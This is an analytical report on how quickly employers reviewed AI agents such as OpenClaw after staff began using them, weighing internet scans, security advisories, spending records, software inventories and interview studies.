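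Balilti also does not explain how Token established that the use lacked approval. The report describes employees as "potentially" outside the view of their security teams, which Business of Tech changed to "Without anyone approving it." Lack of approval is a fair guess, because the name Clawdbot was 25 days old and few security offices could have finished an assessment. But some of the users may have worked in security and been trying out a widely discussed agent.

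According to Tarre, Token looks for Clawdbot by matching identities in cloud services with outside connections, and by watching which apps and access tokens the agent uses. If Token found the 22% this way, the agents had reached company accounts, whether they ran on an office laptop or on a Mac at home. Detecting that access is a strength of the method, but it would have missed an agent that only edited local files.

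### What an internet scan counts

Much larger numbers come from scans of the whole internet. OpenClaw's control page uses network port 18789 and by default accepts connections only from the same machine. Outsiders can see the page if the owner opens the port to other machines or puts a forwarding program in front of it. Cruz thinks many owners do this to reach their assistant from anywhere.

A scanner tries the port on every public internet address and checks whether the reply looks like OpenClaw's. For *OpenClaw in the Wild*, the search company Censys looked for pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control" and found 21,639 on 31 January. The agent had been renamed OpenClaw the day before, so this search would have missed any page whose title had already changed.

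Other counts soon followed. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives more than 40,000 installations in the first 24 hours of scanning, while SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) puts SecurityScorecard's count at 28,663 unique internet addresses. Three days later the total had passed 135,000, according to Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026). On 25 February, the network security company Cato Networks (2026) cited a count of 45,000 from the search engine Shodan.

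The half-million figure is less well supported. Etay Maor of Cato Networks ran a live Censys search during an interview with VentureBeat on 24 March and read out "almost half a million", up from 230,000 a week earlier. The article doesn't give the search terms. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) publishes its query, which found 63,070 installations on Censys a week later.

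| Date in 2026 | Source | Exposed installations | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Pages with either of two older titles |
| 27 January to 8 February | Cruz | Over 30,000 | All seen over 13 days, default port only |
| About 9 February | SecurityScorecard | Over 40,000 | First 24 hours of scanning |
| 12 February | Constantinescu | Over 135,000 | SecurityScorecard's later total |
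| 25 February | Cato Networks | Over 45,000 | Shodan |
| 24 March | VentureBeat | Almost 500,000 | Live Censys search, terms unpublished |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts | 63,070 | Censys, four ports, recently confirmed |

Growth explains some of the early increase, but the counts also measure different things. Cruz's total includes installations that ran for a day and disappeared, which a snapshot on 8 February would have missed. An installation that moved to a new address might count twice. SecurityScorecard's two figures imply about 1.4 installations per address.

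The count of exposed installations was about 87% lower on 31 March than on 24 March, and it is much more likely that Maor's search was broader than that so many installations disappeared in a week. The count of 63,070 deserves more weight because anyone can repeat the query, though the query misses installations on other ports. CyberDesserts goes too far in comparing this count with SecurityScorecard's 135,000 and concluding that exposure fell by 53%. The two companies use similar methods, but nobody ran both searches on the same day to check that they agree.

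Li and colleagues repeat the figure of 500,000 internet-facing installations, but also give 500,000 as the total number running worldwide. Both can be right only if nearly every running copy is exposed to the internet, which is implausible for a program that accepts only local connections by default. Download counts are also a poor measure of use. BCG reports nearly half a million downloads a day, so one week's downloads would exceed the 3 million monthly users that Li and colleagues report. Many of those downloads must be updates or repeats.

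An exposed installation may not belong to a workplace. Cruz says anyone can try OpenClaw on a $5 cloud server, and CyberDesserts found about half of the 63,070 exposed installations it counted on the Chinese cloud services of Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. The address identifies only the cloud provider, whose customer could be a student or a bank's developer. Cruz also traced some installations to healthcare, finance and government organisations, which are better candidates for workplace use. An estimate of unreviewed workplace agents based on these counts would include many hobbyists and miss the most ordinary kind of office use, an employee's copy running on an office laptop with default settings.

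### What a review would have had to absorb

Researchers filed 470 security advisories (notices of flaws) against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April, according to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026). The first 73 came from a coordinated audit. Another 150 arrived in the last 12 days of February, while the developers were still merging fixes for the first batch, and the remaining 247 followed.

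That averages just over six a day. At that rate, about 55 to 175 new advisories would have come out during a single security assessment that took Rutgers' standard 7 to 20 business days.

Slightly more than half of the advisories concerned either the gateway, which connects the agent's parts, or the links to chat platforms. A recurring mistake in the chat links was to decide whom to trust using identity details that senders could change. A reviewer therefore wouldn't have needed to study each advisory. The total depends partly on how many researchers were looking and on what counts as an advisory. Li and colleagues, using public trackers, report more than 100 by April.

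Still, any approval would have covered a version that was soon out of date. VentureBeat reports that OpenClaw had no central way to install fixes, so administrators had to update each copy themselves.

### From first use to first controls

Some employers acted before their staff had installed anything. Jason Grad, who runs the start-up Massive, warned employees off Clawdbot on 26 January, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Meta bans OpenClaw over security fears*. He restricted the agent without a security review, calling it "currently unvetted and high-risk for our environment" in a message that WIRED reported and Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use* quotes. The Meta "ban" in the first headline looks narrower in the WIRED passage, where one executive describes telling his own team to keep OpenClaw off their regular work laptops or risk losing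 their jobs.

Official warnings had begun by 2 February, when the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Warning* (2026) urged users to immediately patch a flaw that let an attacker take over the agent through a malicious link. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) dates the corrected version to 30 January. According to Techzine, the attack worked even on installations that accepted only local connections, so an employer that found no exposed copies could still be at risk. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) followed on 4 February. China's industry ministry urged organisations the next day to audit their exposure and control access, but did not ban the agent, according to StratNews Global.

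On 3 February Ullrich pointed readers to a free script from the security company Knostic that searches a computer for traces such as a folder named `.openclaw`. Token had advised looking for `.clawdbot`, and a company that searched for only one of these names could miss copies installed under the other. Cruz found that installations under another earlier name, Moltbot, kept increasing after the project had become OpenClaw. A reply under Ullrich's post explains that detection on the network is harder because the agent has no central service to contact.

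In March, Nvidia announced NemoClaw, which BCG describes as a security and governance layer on top of OpenClaw. CyberDesserts places the announcement at Nvidia's GTC conference, which VentureBeat's account dates to the week of 16 March. A week later, VentureBeat found that companies still had no built-in way to shut down every copy, so calling NemoClaw a supported enterprise version is generous. Li and colleagues also date Tencent's ClawPro, an adaptation for businesses, to March, without giving a day.

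Nobody recorded the first use at work. Token's finding shows that it happened by 29 January, and it can't have happened under the name Clawdbot much before 4 January. The table shows the lag from both dates.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after 4 January | Days after 29 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massive warns its staff | 26 January | 22 | Three days earlier |
| Belgium's official warning | 2 February | 29 | 4 |
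| Ullrich publicises the free detection script | 3 February | 30 | 5 |
| Chinese bank staff must declare installations | 11 March | 66 | 41 |
| Nvidia's security layer | 16 March at the earliest | 71 | 46 |

If a developer tried Warelay at work on its first day, each figure in the third column would be 41 days longer. Token could evidently detect the agent by 29 January, but only for its customers.

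The Chinese order comes closest to a dated security review. CyberDesserts, citing Bloomberg, reports that the authorities restricted OpenClaw at state enterprises and agencies on 11 March and told bank employees to declare existing copies for review. The reviews therefore began after use had started, and their end dates are unknown. Use in China surged that month, so many of those copies may have been just days old.

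The table gives the dates of the first controls anywhere. An employer that waited for Belgium's warning or Knostic's script before looking for OpenClaw had a longer lag than the table shows, and its review lag was even longer.

### Late 2026, and how typical the case is

OpenClaw kept growing after these controls appeared. *After the Party* (2026) tracks OpenClaw's registry of skills, which are add-ons that teach the agent new tasks. The number of available skills nearly doubled between March and July. Tens of thousands contained signs that they could run commands and use the network, and few had much feedback from users. Automated scanners caught only 22% to 61% of the skills they should have flagged. An employer that approves OpenClaw therefore has to decide which skills to allow without a reliable tool for checking them. Version 2.0, released on 30 August, made installation easier but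 still left the sandbox, which limits what the agent can access, off by default.

Evidence on company policy is thinner, and most restrictions by named employers date from OpenClaw's first weeks. Microsoft's chief executive likened OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May the company was testing a product based on it. Li and colleagues count no Fortune 500 customers as of April. That is compatible with Token's 22%, because employees can use a free program without their company becoming a customer. No one seems to have published a count of employers that have since approved or banned it.

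Sophos, which sells endpoint security, searched its customers' computers for OpenClaw and added a rule to detect it. In *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*, its security chief, McKerchar, considers the agent safe only in a disposable sandbox with no sensitive data. He also thinks most organisations with reasonably mature controls could block it. But few agents get as much attention as OpenClaw, which had more than 360,000 stars, or user bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub by late April. That popularity gave security companies a strong reason to write detection rules quickly, and they would probably take much longer to do so for a little-known agent.

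In another respect, OpenClaw may have been slower than average because it began as one developer's hobby project, with no vendor to answer a security questionnaire or sell a version with company accounts. The vendor of a commercial coding agent can do both from the start, which removes one cause of delay, though the employer still has to do the review.

A contributor to the Cloud Security Alliance site, citing their own company's data, writes that only 2% of shadow IT vendors ever receive a security review. The figure covers all kinds of software, so the share for agents could be higher. But if most unapproved tools are never reviewed, the lags of weeks seen with OpenClaw apply only to the minority that security teams eventually address.

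## What spending, procurement and approval records show

Security reviews usually start when an employee asks to buy a tool. The vendor fills in a security questionnaire, and reviewers assess what data the tool will hold and which systems it can reach. If they are satisfied, lawyers agree the contract and IT sets up the accounts. Each step leaves a dated record, but these records are of limited use for measuring the review lag. Payment records show that AI has spread widely but reveal little about agents, and approval records rarely include the date staff started using the tool.

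Many agents never enter this process. A free tool produces no invoice, and neither does a personal subscription unless the employee expenses it. Even then, the finance department sees the claim after the purchase, and the approving manager is probably checking the amount rather than the tool's access to company files. Open-source agents such as OpenClaw are free, though the company may get a bill for the model they call. A new function in software the company already pays for may not change the invoice.

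Contracts don't reliably reveal such functions either. LaCasse's *How shadow AI and hidden subprocessors are challenging governance and compliance efforts* reports on a study by DataGrail, which sells privacy-management software, of 2,400 business software providers that advertise AI features. DataGrail found that 63.6% of them did not disclose in their data protection documents that another AI provider processed customers' data. A reviewer who relied on those documents would not have known that there was another company to assess. DataGrail's chief executive, Daniel Barber, thinks vendors may be releasing features faster than they update their legal documents. The study concerns where data goes, and many of the features are probably not agents.

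### What payments can show about agents

Ramp (2026), a corporate card and bill payment provider, publishes a monthly AI Index based on card payments, invoices and bank transfers from more than 85,000 American businesses. It identifies AI products from merchant names and receipt line items, and counts a business as an adopter in any month it pays any amount for one. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 56.8% of businesses were adopters in October, with 44.8% paying Anthropic and 40.6% paying OpenAI.

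These are shares of Ramp's customers, although FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes the index as covering "all businesses". AI use could differ greatly between the two groups. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) compares its own March figure of 50.4% with a US government estimate of 18.9%. Ramp argues that surveys under-report AI use, which may explain part of the gap, but its customers may also be quicker than other firms to buy AI.

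The index also misses some AI use among those customers. Ramp acknowledges that it can't count free tools or personal accounts, and according to FRED Blog, it also leaves out AI features built into other software. Open-source models appear only when a business pays a routing platform, a service that gives access to many models. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, 3.6% of businesses pay for one, but these platforms also sell access to closed models, so that figure may include businesses that don't use open-source models.

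Separating agents from other AI is harder. According to TechInformed, Ramp's measure of AI spending covers subscriptions to language models and coding agents, tokens (the units providers bill for when programs use a model) and rented computing power. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* announced separate tracking of subscriptions, coding agents and tokens. That should help, but one Claude subscription can cover both the chatbot and Claude Code, and a token bill could come from an agent or from a program that summarises documents in fixed steps.

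Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, a share Kharazian attributes to coding agents. Customer support's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, possibly because companies are deploying chatbots there. Spending is a poor measure of how much agents do, because prices are falling. In the four weeks to 23 October, token spending among a sample of Ramp's customers rose by 9% while the number of tokens rose by 37%.

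Ramp's figures look low beside Netskope's network logs, in which 75% of organisations used Claude Code by July. Even among large businesses in Ramp's data, only 65.7% paid for any AI in September. The two companies have different customers, and Netskope counts an organisation even if it has only one user. But some of the gap could be real use that an employer's payment records miss, such as Claude Code on a personal subscription. Comparing logs and payments within the same companies would show how much use started without a company purchase.

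Other payment data fill some of the gaps. Brex (2026), another corporate-card company, reports that firms increasingly rent computers for coding agents. Those payments could reveal agents that run in the cloud, where office gateways and laptop scans often miss them. Tedeschi (2026), in *Introducing the Stripe AI Index*, tracks payments to nearly 20,000 AI businesses that use the payment company Stripe, and finds their revenue rose 103% in the year to 8 November. Sellers' records should include subscriptions that employees pay for themselves, but the records don't show whether the buyer used the product at work.

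### Do agents work on Sundays?

Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, tests whether agents are working without people by comparing AI use across the days of the week. If agents ran around the clock, AI use would be spread more evenly over the week than other business activity. But Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to Sunday's 6.5% share of card transactions. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

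This is reasonable evidence that round-the-clock "software factories" are uncommon among these businesses, but the Sunday share does not measure autonomy precisely. Suppose that AI use started by employees follows the card pattern, with 6.5% on Sundays, and that autonomous agents run evenly all week, with one-seventh, or 14.3%, on Sundays. Autonomous agents would then have used about 42% of all tokens in late 2025, when the Sunday share was 9.8%, and none in mid-2026, when it was 6.3%. Such a collapse is implausible at a time when agents were spreading. The mix of customers probably changed too, perhaps because the early ones included more start-ups whose programmers work at weekends.

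Sunday token use very likely grew even as its share fell. It would have grown if total use rose by more than 56% over those three quarters, and total use grew by 37% in four weeks this autumn. Some autonomous agents will also be busiest on weekdays, when customers send the requests those agents answer. The data come from businesses that use Ramp's token-tracking product, and Ramp describes them as unrepresentative of its total AI spending.

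However much use is autonomous, an agent that an employee starts on a workday can still change files and reach accounts that nobody has assessed. The Sunday figures are better evidence of how agents start than of how many have gone unreviewed.

### Expense claims and software inventories

Expense claims come closer to measuring the adoption gap because they often record purchases made outside the normal process. Zylo (2026), which sells software for managing subscriptions, analysed more than 40 million licences and $75 billion in spending. Spending on expensed software rose by 267% in a year, and ChatGPT became the most expensed application. The 267% covers software of all kinds, although Zylo presents it as evidence that shadow AI is accelerating. Zylo's *Discover the Top 15 Most Expensed SaaS Applications in 2025* (Wood, 2025, updated February 2026) lists Apple iCloud, QuickBooks and Spotify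 among the top 15. Only eight of the top 50 applications were built around AI.

None of the top 15 is mainly an agent. OpenAI's API (fifth) and GitHub (fourteenth) could include spending on agents, but the list doesn't show agent spending separately. An expense claim also doesn't prove that nobody reviewed the tool, because an employer may approve a product and let staff buy it individually. CFO Brew's *SaaS budgets bulge due to AI* (2026) equates Zylo's "shadow AI" with tools bought through expenses instead of a formal purchase review, which fairly describes many cases but not all.

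Expensed software made up only 3.7% of software spending but 45% of applications. A company that reviewed everything except expense claims would have covered 96% of its software spending but only 55% of its applications. Expense claims also capture only a small part of unapproved use. Wood reports that 3.4% of employees expense any software, whereas the surveys suggest that between a quarter and a third of UK workers use some unapproved AI. Even if all those claims were for unapproved AI tools, more than six in seven users of unapproved AI would not appear in them. The comparison is rough because the populations differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that most unapproved AI is free or paid for by employees who don't claim the money back.

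Companies that inventory all software disagree about how much of it is approved. BetterCloud's *The 2026 State of SaaS Report* (2026) puts the approved share at 56% of applications, well below the 79% that Reco reported. Torii's *The SaaS Benchmark Annual Report 2026* (2026) classes more than 61% as shadow IT, which leaves less than 39% approved. Torii includes applications found through browser activity and direct sign-ups, and it counts an average of 831 per company. BetterCloud counts 27 AI applications, about 22% of the total, which implies a total of only about 120. A wider search finds more obscure tools, which are the least likely to be approved, so the approved share can fall even when employees haven't changed their behaviour.

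The most relevant inventory comes from Vanta, which sells security compliance software. According to Vanta's *When tokenmaxxing leads to riskmaxxing*, the company connects to the systems through which a customer's staff log in, lists the software it finds there, and compares review rates across types of vendor. Vanta found shadow AI at 70% of companies and classed 55% of the average company's vendors as shadow IT. It claims that only 2% of shadow IT vendors ever receive a security review.

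The 2% figure may partly reflect how Vanta defines a shadow vendor. If a company reviews 30 of its 100 shadow vendors and then reclassifies them as approved, 70 shadow vendors remain and none of them has had a review. Vanta doesn't explain whether reviewed vendors stay in the category. Its data also run only to April 2026, so a vendor that appeared that month had little time to get through a review. Because the method relies on company logins, it can miss personal accounts and home-made agents.

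Vanta's data also show why removing a tool may not shrink the adoption gap for long. In 30 days, employees at the average customer make more than 100 reinstalls of tools that security has revoked. Tools from Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor are among those reinstalled most often. A security team that counted each removal as a closed case would overstate its progress.

### How long approval takes

Companies rarely publish how long their AI review boards take. Wood describes boards with members from procurement, IT, legal, security and accounting, and concedes that they may slow purchases, but does not say how long their reviews take. The best public figures come from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which assesses cloud services for use by US agencies.

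According to FedRAMP (2025), by mid-2024 the programme had authorised fewer than 350 services in ten years, an average of fewer than 50 a year. More than 75 services were waiting for review, and clearing that backlog at the same pace would have taken over 18 months. In September 2025, FedRAMP (2025) reported that it had eliminated the backlog and cut final review to under 30 days. GovWhitePapers reports an improvement from an average of more than 12 months in fiscal 2024 to five weeks.

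Final review is only the last stage of authorisation. FedTech's *FedRamp 20x Opens the Door to Fast Access to Secure Services* (2026) reports that under the old FedRAMP route, providers often spent years preparing documents, finding an agency to sponsor them and waiting. The new route, FedRAMP 20x, removes the need for a sponsor and automates much of the assessment. According to FedRAMP, its first pilot had produced 12 authorisations from 26 submissions by September 2025, and more were to follow. An average time calculated from those 12 would look too short because it would leave out the slower cases. Review lags calculated from a company's closed tickets have the same bias.

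In August 2025, FedRAMP gave priority to AI services that could meet its pilot's requirements within two months, according to GSA (2025), the agency that runs it. The two months was a condition of entry, so it doesn't show how long approval took. The priority was for conversational AI that federal workers would use routinely, which suggests chatbots more than agents. FedRAMP assesses the provider's cloud service. It doesn't decide which files and accounts an agency should let an agent reach, and it doesn't cover a free agent that an employee installs on a laptop.

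### When the agent changes after approval

Even a five-week review can be slow compared with how fast the products change. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* (2026), which keeps a dated log of changes to coding agents, reports that Cursor began testing Projects on 10 September. In Projects, a coordinator in the cloud plans work and delegates it to other agents. It can also start work on a schedule or in response to events in connected services. Someone who reviewed Cursor in August as an editor that a programmer operates would not have considered an agent that starts work by itself.

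Suppose an agent gains a function like this every 13 weeks and the employer starts reviewing each one on the day of release. If the review takes four weeks, the top of Rutgers' standard range, staff can use an unreviewed function 4/13, or 31%, of the time. At five weeks, the share is 38%, and if reviews take longer than 13 weeks, staff always have access to at least one unreviewed function. An employer can avoid this by blocking new functions until their review ends, but only if the vendor allows it.

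Whether an old review still offers protection after an update depends on what it limited. If it gave Cursor read-only access to one code repository, a new planning function can't change the code there, even by delegating tasks. But the approval may mean little after the next release if the reviewer based it on what Cursor did at the time and left the tool with all of the programmer's permissions.

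### The federal list of AI uses

The US government's inventory of AI use cases is the closest thing to a public record of reviewed deployment. Agencies other than the Defense Department and the intelligence community must report every year, and the 2025 edition has 3,611 entries. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts 1,040 deployed systems and 440 pilots, together about 41% of the list. Most of the rest are still in development or have been retired.

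No published count shows how many entries are agents. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) includes a field called "AI Classification" but doesn't list the options. It also lets agencies report common uses that aren't high-impact, such as "generating code using AI", collectively. A coding agent that thousands of federal programmers use could therefore appear as one entry, the same as a forecasting model that one office runs twice a year.

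The list is also a poor guide to growth. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a 105% increase from 1,757 entries in 2024, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports a 69% increase, which implies about 2,140 entries in 2024. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, but its spokesperson told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that the agency's actual use had not changed much and that the new total included research projects it had not previously reported.

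NASA provides the clearest evidence of how much AI can be missing from an official list. Its 2024 inventory had only about 4% as many entries as the next one, even though the agency described little change in use. Uses missing from the list may still have been reviewed. NASA says all its use cases completed an impact assessment, and the rules exempt some research. Brookings says the AI projects of the Department of Government Efficiency were also omitted, but doesn't estimate their number.

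Audits have mostly checked the entries that agencies submitted. GAO, the audit office of Congress, examined inventories for fiscal 2022 and found incomplete or inaccurate data at 15 of 20 agencies. Some had left out required details, and two had listed uses that turned out not to be AI. To find AI that agencies had not listed, an auditor would need to compare the inventory with something like network logs or scans.

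Being on the list doesn't prove that anyone reviewed a system, either. AI Analytics counted 445 high-impact uses, which agencies must hold to stricter safeguards. Of these, 37 have an established independent review, 90 have one in progress, and 318 have no answer recorded. Those 318 are about seven in ten high-impact uses, though AI Analytics mistakenly describes the figure as a share of agencies. The guidance requires an answer only for fully deployed uses. Among those, Brookings found that more than 85% of high-impact uses lacked some of the required information on managing risk. The missing answers may reflect poor paperwork, missing reviews or both.

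The inventory has fields for when each use became operational or its pilot began, and for whether the use has an authorization to operate, an agency's formal approval to run a system. It has no field for when the agency granted that authorization. Adding that date would let anyone calculate a lag, but the authorization may cover a larger system that was running years before the agency added AI to it. The inventory would therefore also need the date when someone assessed the AI function itself.

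### The record that would measure the lag

None of the published datasets described here gives both the date each agent was first used and the date it was approved. Vanta could probably compile something close to this, because its software discovers vendors and its customers use it to manage reviews. A suitable record would list every known agent, including those never reviewed. For each one, it would give the date of first use and the evidence for that date, when the security team found out, when the review ended, and which accounts and tools the review covered. It would also give the dates of later changes to the agent's functions or access, and of any reviews that followed.

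The evidence used to date first use matters because each department in a company sees a different starting point. Suppose an employee starts using a free agent on 3 March and files an expense claim for a paid subscription on 20 April. The security team learns of the use on 1 June, and the review ends on 30 June. The review lag, measured from first use to the end of the review, is 119 days, but the security team would record 29 days and the finance department 71.

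## Interviews in critical infrastructure: many chatbots, no unreviewed agents reported

Purchase and approval records can show that staff started using a tool before its review ended, but not why they didn't wait. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, explored the reasons in interviews with 32 senior people at 27 communications, energy and water organisations. Participants at 26 of the organisations described shadow AI as common. Nobody reported an unreviewed agent, though few were well placed to notice one.

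The interviews ran from December 2025 to April 2026 and lasted 45 to 60 minutes each. The UK AI Security Institute funded the work with a grant, so unlike most of the surveys, it had no sponsor with a product to sell. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues don't report how many participants raised each theme, because they didn't design the sample to support percentages. One leader guessed that "close to 80 or 90%" of people in their organisation used shadow AI, far above the quarter to a third of UK workers that the surveys suggest.

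### Why staff did not wait

Participants mainly attributed shadow AI to time pressure. Staff used chatbots to draft reports, summarise documents and make sense of regulations. The tools were cheap or free and often already on their phones. Some executives were enthusiastic about AI before their organisation had rules for it, and employees took this as permission to experiment.

In Okta's survey, workers complained that approval was slow. The interviews suggest that budgeting also causes delay, which a faster security office couldn't fix. One participant described five-year planning cycles, and another described four-year regulatory cycles in which an operator could miss an opportunity if it hadn't planned the investment early. If an operator could fund new software only at the start of each four-year cycle, the average wait for money would be two years for needs that arose at random times,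 whereas an employee can buy a personal subscription in minutes.

Approved tools also did less than staff wanted. Some couldn't handle the data that employees needed to work on, and some internal databases dated from the 1980s. Even a good approved tool could come too late to change habits. One participant said that people were already using ChatGPT when the organisation wrote its policies, and that many kept using it.

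These are mostly managers' explanations of other people's behaviour, but doctors in Sweden have given similar reasons first-hand. For *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, Petersson, Irgang and colleagues (2026) analysed written answers from 357 doctors who used AI at work. The questionnaire asked how AI had changed their work and, to the researchers' surprise, doctors volunteered that they used unauthorised tools, mainly ChatGPT on personal accounts. The doctors used it for second opinions and for letters that patients could understand, partly to make up for what their hospitals' systems lacked. The answers date from December 2023 and January 2024, so they provide little evidence about agents.

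### Vendors' new features and administrators' rights

Some unreviewed AI arrived without any employee choosing it. Participants described vendors switching on AI features in products the organisation had already approved, sometimes mentioning AI only in the small print. Curious employees then tried the features before security staff had assessed them. Other participants complained that vendors changed the underlying model whenever they liked. One participant worried that a new AI feature could reveal a colleague's salary by drawing on data the employee already had permission to see. Because that access is permitted, it might not look wrong in an access log.

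*Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance* (Karaosman, Rizvani and Pekaric, 2026) reports a similar problem at banks. Based on six interviews and 14 survey responses at banks and consultancies, it concludes that firms often adopt AI because a vendor bundles it into a licence, rather than because they clearly need it. It also reports that staff used public language models despite their institution's restrictions.

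The accounts in the Australian study that are most worrying for agents concern technical staff. One participant said that administrators "can install anything", and another described tools being installed without approval. Developers also installed tools or started models before asking. An administrator's agent could change far more than an office worker's, so a rule that stops only ordinary employees from installing software doesn't cover the people whose agents could do the most damage.

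### Monitoring, substitutes and doubts about bans

Most of the organisations preferred monitoring staff's use of AI to blocking it. They used security products such as Microsoft Defender, CrowdStrike and Netskope to see which AI services staff used and what they uploaded, and then talked to the people involved. One organisation's software for preventing data leaks raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month.

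Many organisations also offered a substitute, usually Microsoft Copilot, and several waited until it was available before restricting public chatbots. Participants thought this reduced shadow AI without ending it. Some organisations blocked particular tools, displayed warnings about sensitive data, or granted exceptions to people who formally accepted the risk.

Few participants believed that a ban could eliminate shadow AI. Staff can switch to their own phones or photograph the screen, and several participants feared that a ban would only hide the use from them. But most of these leaders worked at organisations that had chosen not to ban AI tools outright, so they were also defending their own policy. The one organisation that reported no shadow AI credited early, comprehensive blocking, but the interview doesn't show whether the ban worked or staff moved to personal devices that its leaders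 couldn't monitor.

Britain's health service acted in the opposite order, banning tools first and listing alternatives later. In June 2025, NHS England told healthcare providers to stop using AI transcription tools that didn't meet national standards. Tech Monitor reported that several were still in widespread clinical use. In January 2026, NHS England published a registry of 19 suppliers, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS urges sector to take advantage of AI scribes* (2026). Suppliers certify themselves, so a hospital would still need to do its own review. Neither article gives usage figures from before and after each step, which would show whether the ban or the registry made more difference.

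Substitutes also go out of date. An approved chatbot may replace ChatGPT for drafting letters, but it won't satisfy a developer who wants a coding agent. Rader and Brownstein (2026) write in *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility*, a commentary from Boston Children's Hospital, that even well-resourced hospitals struggle to keep up with new tools. The commentary has no new data on this. They also argue that faster approval won't be enough unless hospitals earn the trust of patients and staff.

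### What participants meant by an agent

Participants who discussed agents were fairly definite. One said, "It's just chat," and another said the organisation wasn't seeing CrewAI or similar agent platforms at all. The study's results section reports "no evidence" of unreviewed agents, but its conclusion reports "little evidence" of autonomous deployment.

The definition of agentic AI may partly explain why participants reported no unreviewed agents. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues describe agentic AI as capable of autonomous planning and coordinated work across different tools, and participants seem to have pictured something large and custom-built. They might not have thought of a coding agent on one developer's laptop, although it passes Canale and Soulis's three-part test. One participant said that staff used "Claude for coding", which could mean pasting code into a chatbot or running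 Claude Code. The published interview questions refer to "AI tools and tasks" but not to agents, though the interviewers could ask follow-up questions.

### Restraint in regulated sectors

Employers in these sectors may really have kept agents out. At least one of the 27 organisations had turned off agent functions in an AI product while leaving its other features on, and another participant described the most sensitive systems as tightly locked down.

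Other interviews also show companies being careful with agents. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies, some in regulated fields. Seven companies regularly used only AI assistants in production, with agents playing a minor role. Four gave agents limited tasks such as reviewing code, and people or automated tests checked the results. Only one used several agents together. A company in a safety-regulated field required two people to evaluate code reviews.

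But this evidence is about agents that companies deploy officially. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues classified each company by its most advanced established practice, so a company with an approved assistant would be classified the same way even if a developer was secretly running an agent. They also acknowledge that participants may not have known about practices elsewhere in their organisations.

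Staff in the Australian study evidently used chatbots despite their leaders' caution, so if that caution explains why no unreviewed agents were reported, it must be more effective against agents than against chatbots. This is plausible because employees can use a chatbot on a personal phone, whereas an agent that acts on company systems usually needs software on a company computer or a connection to a company account, and the employer can block both. This would hold back most employees, but not an administrator who can install anything.

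Australia's financial regulator, APRA, found less restraint in another heavily regulated sector. In late 2025 it examined a group of large banks, insurers and pension funds, and found that staff were using AI tools outside approved controls (APRA, 2026). Many firms relied on written policy or on detecting misuse afterwards, and had no technical barrier to prevent it. Their systems for managing logins and access had not adapted to AI agents, and many internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills to assess them. APRA doesn't report how many agents had gone unreviewed, but its findings give reason to doubt that regulation alone kept such agents out of the energy and water companies.

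### The date of the interviews

The interviews took place while agents were spreading quickly, as Netskope's figures for Claude Code show. The study doesn't date individual interviews, so a participant who reported no agents may have spoken in December, before most people had heard of OpenClaw, or in April. Someone who correctly reported no agents in December could easily have had some by summer.

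A later survey in health care suggests the change but doesn't confirm it. *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval* (Gliadkovskaya, 2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of healthcare organisations deploy AI tools or agents without formal IT approval "at least sometimes", based on a survey for Imprivata, a digital security company. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) gives the figure as 72% of 250 security and AI officials, without the words "at least sometimes". The same survey found agents in production at 28% of organisations. The 72% covers both tools and agents, so the unapproved ones could all have been chatbots.

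### What senior leaders can see

The strongest reason to doubt the negative finding is that only one of the 32 participants worked in security and risk, and only two in IT architecture or operations. Most of the others were executives, senior managers or heads of digital and AI teams, who would often have relied on monitoring that mainly catches traffic to public AI services. One participant said that leak detection worked only "to some extent".

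One organisation discovered the home-built document-search systems only when their builders wanted to share them, which shows how much leaders can miss. A home-built agent would be at least as hard to notice.

How much the negative finding is worth depends on how often a leader would know. Suppose that each of the 27 organisations had a 50% chance of having an unreviewed agent, and that wherever there was one, participants had a 50% chance of knowing about it and mentioning it. The chance that no organisation would report one is

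(1 − 0.5 × 0.5)^27 ≈ 0.0004,

or about 1 in 2,400. If the chance of knowing and mentioning it were only 5%, the result would be

(1 − 0.5 × 0.05)^27 ≈ 0.50.

In the first case, 27 negative answers would be strong evidence that unreviewed agents were less common than assumed. In the second, that result would occur at least half the time. The true figure is probably higher for popular commercial agents than for home-made ones.

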